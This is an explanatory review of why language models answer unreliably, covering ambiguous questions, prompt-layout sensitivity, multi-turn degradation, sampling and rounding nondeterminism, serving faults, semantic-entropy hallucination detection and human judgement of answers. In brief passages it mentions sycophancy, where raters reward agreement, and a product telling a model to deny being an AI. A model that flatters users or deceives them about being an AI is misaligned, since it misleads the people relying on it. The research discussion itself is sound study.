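Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked the questions, the models nearly always answered without seeking clarification. Claude models asked for clarification most often, in up to about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made answers more accurate but clarifying questions even rarer.

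Su and Cardie conclude that the models know about the ambiguity but don't show it, though the evidence that they know is not that strong. Most of the models were noticeably worse at recognising unambiguous questions, and a model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. In the ordinary test, the models were also told to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. Compared with people, the models blamed a shared name too often and mentioned scope too rarely, so a model may miss that "Where did fighting happen?" is unclear even when it looks for ambiguity.

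The newest models in that study date from 2025. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested whether more advanced models ask useful questions about ambiguous programming tasks. They often failed to identify what was missing from the task or to ask the right follow-up question. Extra reasoning could improve their code but did not reliably improve their questions.

### Rewarding a question for what comes later

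Models rarely ask which meaning the user intended, perhaps because the raters whose choices guide post-training usually judge only the next reply, not the conversation that follows. If a user asks for a date without saying which war they mean, a clarifying question gives no date, while "1941" looks complete. If 60% of raters have the Second World War in mind, they will prefer "1941" because it is the date they wanted. They will outvote the other 40%, who would have been better off with the question.

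Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggested this explanation and a way round it. Their method delays the rating until the user has replied and the model has answered:

1. A model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer to the same query.
2. For each answer that human annotators had given to the query, a program plays a user who wants that answer and replies to each clarifying question.
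3. The model gives its final answer to each simulated user.
4. A clarifying question scores the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer scores the share it satisfies straight away, and wins any tie.
5. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring replies.

In the war example, the clarifying question would score 100% and "1941" would score 60%. If everyone meant the same war, the two would score the same and the tie would go to the direct answer, which teaches the model not to ask needlessly.

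The researchers tested the method on 1,960 questions with three small models. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that balances how many of a model's answers were right against how many of the right answers it found:

| Behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on sample questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
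| Always asks, further trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, further trained on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training that simulated later turns improved scores by 4 to 6 points over training on single-turn ratings. Both versions always asked a clarifying question, so the comparison shows which training produces better questions but does not directly test whether single-turn ratings stop models from asking.

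Some of the improvement may also have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. The simulated user knew the intended answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that contained it, the others could still narrow down the possible answers. This would explain why asking for clarification also raised scores on questions with only one meaning, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2.

Deciding when to ask a clarifying question was harder. The Llama 2 version that could choose asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. It was better at identifying when its direct answer would be correct, which may matter more to a user than whether the question is ambiguous.

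### Changing the layout but not the meaning

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied prompt formatting, such as capitals, spaces, line breaks and the punctuation after "Answer", while keeping the wording and worked examples the same. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points on one task. In a wider search, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points.

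Layout could also change which model looked better. Two LLaMA-2 models were compared, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. If one led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in a different layout. Typical layouts differ by less than the reported gaps, which compare the highest-scoring layout with the lowest.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the effect to the scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a simple rule compared the probabilities of the answer options, much as Sclar and colleagues had done in their main tests. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 28 points to 0.5.

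The model itself still changed some of its answers. Human annotators checked the replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, all 12 versions of the instructions led to the same verdict, right or wrong, and for the rest, at least one version changed the verdict, even under greedy decoding. Only 52% of the very hard science questions got the same verdict every time. A user with one question can't ignore these changes, though a developer comparing average scores mostly can.

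Layout still causes trouble in some set-ups. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models while varying the instructions about output format. Some models were far more sensitive than others, and much of the difference in accuracy depended on whether software could extract an answer from the reply. That part of the problem largely disappears when a person reads the reply.

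### One message or several turns

People often supply missing information bit by bit. Laban and colleagues tested how this affects 15 models by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One of these, a problem about snowballs, begins with the question of when Jay will be ready. Later pieces add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

Each model received the tasks in three ways: as the original instruction, as a list of all its pieces in one message, and as a conversation in which a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The list is a control for rewording. If a model does well with the list but badly in the conversation, the pieces contain enough information.

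The six tasks included writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. Models scored 39% lower on average in the conversations than with the original instructions, but kept 95% of their original performance with the lists. They did worse in the conversations even though they had several chances to give a correct answer, and the conversation ended as soon as they gave one.

The researchers ran every task ten times to separate lost ability from lost consistency. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores, and inconsistency by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Ability fell by 16%, while inconsistency rose by 112%.

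This split may understate the loss of ability. Four of the six tasks scored each run only as right or wrong. With ten such runs, any number of successes from two to eight gives 100 for both ability and inconsistency. A fall from ten successes to five would therefore count entirely as lost consistency, and a fall from eight to two would not affect either measure. The result does show that models can often still solve the task on a good run.

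Laban and colleagues found that models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then build on their own wrong attempts. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest, and their longer replies left more room for assumptions. However, two models translated text about as well when it arrived a few sentences at a time as when it arrived all at once, probably because new sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones.

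Repeating the information helped, but only partly. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |

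In the last row, the model had the same complete list as in the second row, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The earlier conversation must have lowered its score.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss of performance in multi-turn conversation to a misunderstanding between user and model. Training for helpfulness encourages the model to give a provisional answer, and the simulated user never objects if that answer is wrong. When the user adds another detail instead, the model may treat this as approval of its answer. They recovered much of the lost performance by having a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction.

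They also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation leaves out part of what the user wants. That may be true of real users, but in this experiment the user has given all the information by the last turn. *Found in Conversation* (2026) also provides evidence against the claim. The models it tested scored at least 31% lower on maths problems when the information was spread over several turns, and a form of self-training recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. All but the smallest model kept their ability to solve problems given in one message.

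*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 questions that require several facts. Without a search tool, the models scored 17% (4.0 points) lower in conversation. Rewording accounted for 2.5 of those points and the separate turns for 1.5. With search tools, the average loss was 11.7%. Inconsistency rose by 47%, while ability fell by only 1.9 points.

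The effect therefore persists in newer models, but it was much smaller here than in the original study. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model writing a short factual answer has less of its own earlier work to build on than one writing a program. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points on average with search, while Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7.

Conversation also affected what the search tools found. A keyword search found 45.6% of the needed passages when given the original question but only 18.6% when given the reworded list. Clues such as "whoever does the voice of Glenn Quagmire" probably share fewer words with the right page. But even when the searches for both versions found every needed passage, the models scored 11.6 points lower in conversation, so poor searches were not the only problem.

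### Finding out what is wrong with the question

One way to check a question for ambiguity is to have several people separately write down what it means and what kind of answer would satisfy them. They should do this before they see the model's answer, which could suggest a reading. If the question asks for the date of a war, and six out of ten people mean one war while four mean another, no single date can satisfy more than six. Ten people are enough to reveal a common second meaning, but if only 10% of askers have a meaning in mind, a group of ten will miss it about 35% of the time.

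The tester can then state the intended reading, for example "When did the United States enter the First World War?" If the model gives the correct year, 1917, it had the fact and had answered about a different war. If it still gives a wrong year, the error has another cause.

To check a suspected false assumption, the tester should ask about it neutrally in a new conversation, such as "Did Anne Frank have any children?" A model that answers this correctly but also supplies a year for Goethe's birth has the relevant knowledge but did not correct the false assumption. This resembles agreeing with a user's opinion, although the user has not expressed one. The tester should also include similar questions with true assumptions, to check that the model does not object to those too.

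A test of sensitivity to wording needs paraphrases that the same people agree mean the same thing. Answers can vary between runs of the same prompt, so each version needs several runs. If the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version, the wording matters. A person should read the replies, because a strict scoring program may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form.

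If a long conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues recommend asking the model to gather everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. The user should first check that the summary contains none of the model's own assumptions. If the new conversation succeeds several times where the old one kept failing, the user had given enough information and the earlier turns were probably the problem. If it fails too, the summary may still lack something the answer depends on, and someone who hasn't seen the conversation is more likely to notice what is missing.

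## Why does the same question get different answers?

Even a clear and complete question can get different answers from the same model, usually because most chatbots sample each token at random from the model's probabilities. Answers can also vary with random sampling switched off, because of rounding in the model's arithmetic or faults in the software that runs it.

### From scores to a token

The softmax formula turns the model's score for each token, its logit, into a probability:

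p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here p_i is the probability of token i, z_i is its score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token gets 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. At temperature 0.5, the division doubles every score, which widens the gaps:

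| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

Temperature 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as greedy decoding.

Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens. Under top-p sampling, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities total at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 100%. With p = 0.9 and temperature 1, the first two tokens in the example total 91%, so the third drops out and the others rise to 73% and 27%. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as the typical threshold for Claude. Such a cut-off removes tokens that would be nonsense in context but usually keeps a plausible wrong year.

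Neither setting distinguishes true answers from false ones. In the bridge example, the model gives 1931 a probability of 45% and 1930 a probability of 30%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises 1931 to about 67%. Most of that increase comes from the unlikely years, and 1930 stays at about 30%. If 1930 had been the more probable answer, lowering the temperature would have made the error more common.

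Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it picks one token at a time. Suppose a reply about when the bridge opened begins "It was" with probability 55% and "It opened" with probability 45%. "It was" usually continues with "completed in 1930", which gives the year of completion instead, and leads to 1931 only 20% of the time. "It opened" always leads to 1931. Sampled replies give 1931 in 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 = 56% of cases, but greedy decoding always picks "was", the likelier token, and ends with 1930.

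### Single tokens that redirect an answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for such turning points in GPT-3.5's answers. They had the model write an answer, including its reasoning steps, with greedy decoding. At every position in that text, they tried each token with a probability of at least 5% and, for each one, let the model finish the answer 30 times with random sampling. They counted the final answers to estimate how uncertain the outcome still was at each position.

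One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Before the model named an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. With greedy decoding, the model then named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967, and from there almost every continuation gave her as the final answer. The next step placed her in a film she did not appear in. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so measuring it only at the end would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

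Some turning points were less obvious. In a physics problem, the model wrote an equation that gives the right answer, 8.9, but then stated the result as 9.8. At that point, the digit 9 had a probability of 54% and the digit 8 had 29%. In a maths problem, the most common final answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed the words "weekly consumption", and $504 if the word "by" followed them. Both were wrong. The correct answer, 21, had been the most common outcome at the start of the text, but greedy decoding did not reach it.

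How often these abrupt changes happen depends on the task. A statistical test found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, and in 43% of answers to exam-style questions. The figure was 27 to 32% for maths problems and questions that require linking facts, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple puzzle about coin flips. Most tasks had only about 30 questions, so these percentages are rough.

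With 30 continuations, a true share of 50% is typically measured about nine percentage points too high or too low by chance, so some apparent turning points could be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) checked this on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, using 200 continuations at each point and 1,000 in a few cases. Most of the small jumps disappeared, and the remaining noise shrank with the square root of the number of samples, as sampling noise should. A few sharp changes remained, which suggests that most tokens make little difference to the final answer but an occasional one can decide it.

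### Why temperature zero can still vary

Even under greedy decoding, which should always produce the same text from the same prompt, the output often varies. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Language models add very many numbers for each token, and tiny rounding differences can change which token ranks highest when two are nearly tied.

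In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the changing order of additions mainly to server load. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The software divides the additions among the processor's cores differently depending on the batch size, so the rounding in one user's answer depends on how many other people are using the server.

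*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also gives a common alternative explanation, that parallel computations run in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab objects that the operations a model uses to generate text do not normally depend on which core finishes first. Its researchers multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got the same result every time. On this account, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers, but users cannot control what others send. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that the developers of the serving software SGLang adopted this explanation and built on the proposed fix.

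Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference was harmless, but the texts diverged further afterwards.

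The repair was to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. This made all 1,000 texts identical but slowed the server. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the repair and 42 seconds with an improved one. The repair makes answers repeatable but no more accurate, so if the highest-scoring birthplace were wrong, the server would return it every time.

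Yuan and colleagues measured how much rounding affects test scores. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. They compared a common 16-bit number format, BF16, which keeps two or three significant digits, with a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on two sets of maths problems:

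| Model | AIME'24, 16-bit | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models and write much longer answers, so a small difference has more chances to change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and more text in which its effects can grow. In one example, the leading tokens were "know" and "have". "Know" was more likely in one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), but "have" was very slightly more likely in another (46.65% to 46.64%). For the first model in the table, over 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point in the 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% in the 32-bit format.

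The figure of 9.15 points corresponds to a little under three problems, since AIME'24 has only 30. It measures the spread in scores, not lost accuracy, because rounding can turn a wrong answer into a right one as easily as the reverse. When two models are compared on a small test, a lead of a few points from a single greedy run may come from the hardware.

Using more digits solves most of the problem but roughly doubles the memory and time a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which saves 34% of the memory. They also recommend averaging several random samples where resources allow, but their own tests with sampling still varied between set-ups, even in the 32-bit format. With 30 problems and 16 samples of each, the random draw alone could easily cause a spread of one or two points, so it is hard to tell how much rounding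 added.

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

The software around a model can also make its answers worse. In August 2025, some Claude users began to complain about the quality of its replies. Anthropic found three separate faults in the systems that run the models and attributed the problem to these alone. If that is right, models with the same weights were giving worse answers than before.

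The earliest fault began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests by mistake to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long prompts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load sent many more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% were misrouted. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later ones tended to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers to short prompts.

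A faulty configuration change on 25 August caused a different problem, occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An English reply might contain a Thai greeting, or a program an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault was in the selection of tokens. For speed, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, so the most probable token could be missing from the list. In the bridge example, losing 1931 would leave 1930 as the top choice, even under greedy decoding. Anthropic had noticed tokens going missing in December 2024 and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers corrected what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround, which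 exposed the compiler bug. Whether the bug appeared depended on the batch size and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It has since switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's tests before and after release missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so benchmark scores, which were already noisy, hardly changed. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, which looked like random variation, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. A growing number of complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, and later reports about Claude Opus 3 helped it recognise that the compiler bug might have spread to that model. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters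 and plans to run quality checks continuously on the live systems.

Outsiders can't check the company's own account, but it does show that quality can fall without the developer changing the model.

### Measuring disagreement by meaning

Variation between answers can be a sign of guessing, as with the three birthdays from DeepSeek-V3. But wording can vary even when the meaning doesn't. For example, "1931", "It opened in 1931" and "The bridge opened in 1931" all give the same answer.

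Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a study published in *Nature*, deal with this by measuring disagreement between meanings. They target what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail such as the random draw can change them. When they asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Their method has three steps:

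1. Ask the model the same question several times at temperature 1. They used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. GPT-3.5 made this judgement in the main tests.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of each group.

Suppose six of ten answers say 1931, three say 1930 and one says 1987. The semantic entropy is

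−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten with different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This version only counts answers, so it works when a model's probabilities are unavailable. The main version weights each answer by its probability, and the two performed about equally well.

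The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. With semantic entropy, this happened 79.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy calculated from exact wordings scored 69.1%, asking the model whether its answer was true scored 69.8%, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state scored 68.7%. The advantage of semantic entropy was consistent across model families and sizes, although all of these models are now old.

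The 79.0% score is based on wrong answers of every kind, including consistent ones that the method cannot detect, so it probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. Even so, a wrong answer looks more certain than a right one in about a fifth of comparisons. A system can use the method to decline to answer the questions with the highest entropy, much as the two-answer consistency check made models abstain more often.

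The method also gives false alarms. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when a television company had launched its digital service, some answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The software put them in separate groups because the year doesn't imply the day, and it wrongly treated the model as uncertain. An ambiguous question can also cause a false alarm. If six answers to "When did the United States enter the war?" give the date for the Second World War, three for the First and one for the Korean War, the entropy is again 0.90, though every date is correct for some reading of the question.

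Temperature also affects entropy. For the three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44, although the model is unchanged. Entropies are therefore comparable only if the sampling settings are the same.

Later methods try to improve the grouping or reduce the computation. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes several. One estimates how many meanings the sample has missed. A sample of ten answers will miss an answer with a 5% probability about 60% of the time. Kernel Language Entropy replaces strict groups with degrees of similarity, which should help when one answer gives a year and another a full date. Another method compares answers from different models. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) corrects for uncertainty in the answers' probabilities, though its tests covered only small models.

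Methods that sample repeatedly perform better than those that examine a single answer but need more computation, according to *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). *HEDGE* (2025) describes a less computationally demanding method, in which a small predictor estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state. Comparing methods takes some care because "semantic entropy" can refer to slightly different procedures. For example, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses a different program from some earlier versions of the procedure to judge which answers mean the same.

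### A falsehood repeated every time

If a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, the answers form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. By this measure, the model is as certain as it can be. A common error in the training text could produce this result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and argue that consistent errors have other causes and need other methods. *From Tokens to Semantics* reports that confident, consistent hallucinations are still hard to identify in 2026. Comparing different models may expose some of them, but not an error that all the models learned from the same web pages.

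Majority voting has the same weakness. The software samples several answers and returns the most common one. Taking more samples makes it more likely to return the answer the model gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose there is only one wrong alternative. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a vote among 11 samples is right about 75% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98% of the time. If each sample has only a 40% chance, the same votes are right about 25% and 2% of the time.

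Voting can still improve on greedy decoding. In the example where the reply began with "It was" or "It opened", a vote among enough samples would return 1931, because 56% of complete answers give that year. Voting also works well against random slips, such as wrong carries in long sums, because they tend to produce a different wrong total each time.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) makes a stronger claim for this approach, that redundancy "guarantees" reliable outputs. Whether it does depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of its answers right. If it has a 90% chance of being right on each question, and the samples are independent, a majority vote among 11 samples is right more than 99.9% of the time. If instead it always gets nine questions in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single answer. Average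 accuracy is the same in both cases, and real models probably fall somewhere between them. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how the errors are spread, and taking more samples does not make that assumption true.

### What repeated runs can reveal

A few samples can easily miss an occasional error. If a model gives a wrong answer 20% of the time, five samples will all be right about a third of the time, and ten samples about 11% of the time. Each sample needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may copy it.

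Testers who control the temperature can also repeat the question at 0. If the answers vary at temperature 1 but not at 0, the random draw explains the variation. If they still vary at 0, rounding is a likely cause, and the tester can look for its effect at the first token where two answers differ. Some services reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so the tester can check for a near-tie there.

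To check a suspicious claim in the middle of a long answer, a tester can cut the text just before the claim and have the model continue from there several times. If the continuations make conflicting claims, the model's prediction was uncertain at that point, even if the rest of the answer sounds certain. Cutting at the end of the answer would reveal little, because the remaining text would already contain the claim.

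A serving fault is harder to catch. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, 100 test questions have only a 55% chance of reaching it at least once, and a single bad answer among 100 looks like an ordinary mistake. The tester needs to run a fixed set of questions regularly and record the date, provider and settings each time. A sudden drop in accuracy while the model's version stays the same suggests a server fault. Running the questions through a second provider of the same model also helps. Two of Anthropic's three faults did not affect other companies' platforms, so the same questions might have got normal answers there.

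## How do readers and graders misjudge an answer?

After a model finishes an answer, a person or a program still has to decide what the answer means and whether it is right. A reader may believe a false date because a confident explanation accompanies it, and a grading program may reject a correct number because of a space between two digits. Grading mistakes also distort what we know about models, because published error rates depend on grading.

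### Is a model's answer a statement at all?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that readers easily misunderstand what a model gives them. If a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model returns "Neil Armstrong", the user has in effect asked which words are likely to follow that text in human writing. "Twinkle twinkle" produces "little star", and a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring's destruction produces "the Shire". The model's basic operation is the same in all three cases, but to a reader the first answer is true of the real world, the second completes a rhyme, and the third is true only in Tolkien's novels.

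This argument is about the model alone, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that chatbots are "just" next-token predictors and so can never have beliefs. He thinks the word "belief" fits better as a system gains more ways to check the world, such as images, web pages or a robot's body. A simple text-only chatbot cannot check whether a particular pot is full of water.

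Post-training may change what a model's outputs are for. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that training for correctness may give the outputs the function of describing the world, which pretraining alone does not. Shanahan argued in 2022 that post-training only slightly changes the question a model answers, from which words are likely to come next to which likely words raters would approve of. The two views are compatible if raters check facts, because they will then tend to approve of true answers. When raters reward agreement instead, as in the research on sycophancy, their approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

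Butlin and Viebahn still deny that current models make assertions. They argue that an asserter must be open to sanction, which means that others track its credibility, it responds to this tracking, and losing credibility is bad for it. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. It meets the first two conditions, but hardly anyone would say it asserts the temperature. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, reply that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day has some of the abilities of an adult speaker, and they place what chatbots do in a similar in-between category, "proto-assertion".

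Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, in which the outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Williams and Bayne object that this view leaves no real difference between a chatbot and a calculator.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to someone who only wants to know when a bridge opened. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) quotes a question about why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. It points out that the mental states behind a message may not affect how listeners learn from it. Travellers can rely on either announcement if the airport's information is usually right.

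### Fiction and role-play

The reader needs to know whether a text is meant as fact. Williams and Bayne note that a false statement causes less concern when the prompt asked for a short story. But fact and fiction can become hard to distinguish within a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a story in which the local bridge opens in 1890, and ten messages later asks when the bridge opened. If the model replies "1890", the user can't tell from the reply whether it means the bridge in the story or the real one.

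*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's standard that Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". If a user asks Claude to play a human and keep claiming to be one, Anthropic allows it to stay in character when the user later asks whether it is an AI. But a company that builds a product on Claude may not instruct it to deny being an AI to users who sincerely want to know.

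The sentence "I am human" can be part of a game in one conversation and a deception in another, and a grader who sees only the last reply cannot tell which it is. The document describes Anthropic's aims, so it is not evidence of how often Claude meets them.

### How well do people judge whether a model is right?

Readers often have only the wording of an answer to judge it by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well readers can do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

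GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its answer being right. Each of the 301 participants, all living in the United States, saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probability.

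The researchers measured how well people judged answers in two ways. The first, calibration error, groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps. Suppose people give ten answers a 90% chance of being right and six are right, a gap of 30 points. They give ten others a 50% chance and five are right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is then 15 points. The second measure, discrimination, is how often people give a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

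| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, people with ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error, people with matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, model's own probabilities | 75.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |
| Discrimination, people with ordinary explanations | 58.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
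| Discrimination, people with matched wording | 69.4% | 65.2% | 68.9% |

When given ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. On the exam questions, people's mistakes came mostly from trusting the models too much. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

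The choice of questions may account for some of the excess trust. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o mini got 85% right in a wider sample of trivia but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose readers had the largest calibration error of all, because its accuracy was almost the same on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

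### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the replies. Each reply was worded as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and had a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34.

Participants rightly trusted an answer less when its wording expressed doubt. They also trusted it more when its explanation was longer, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none.

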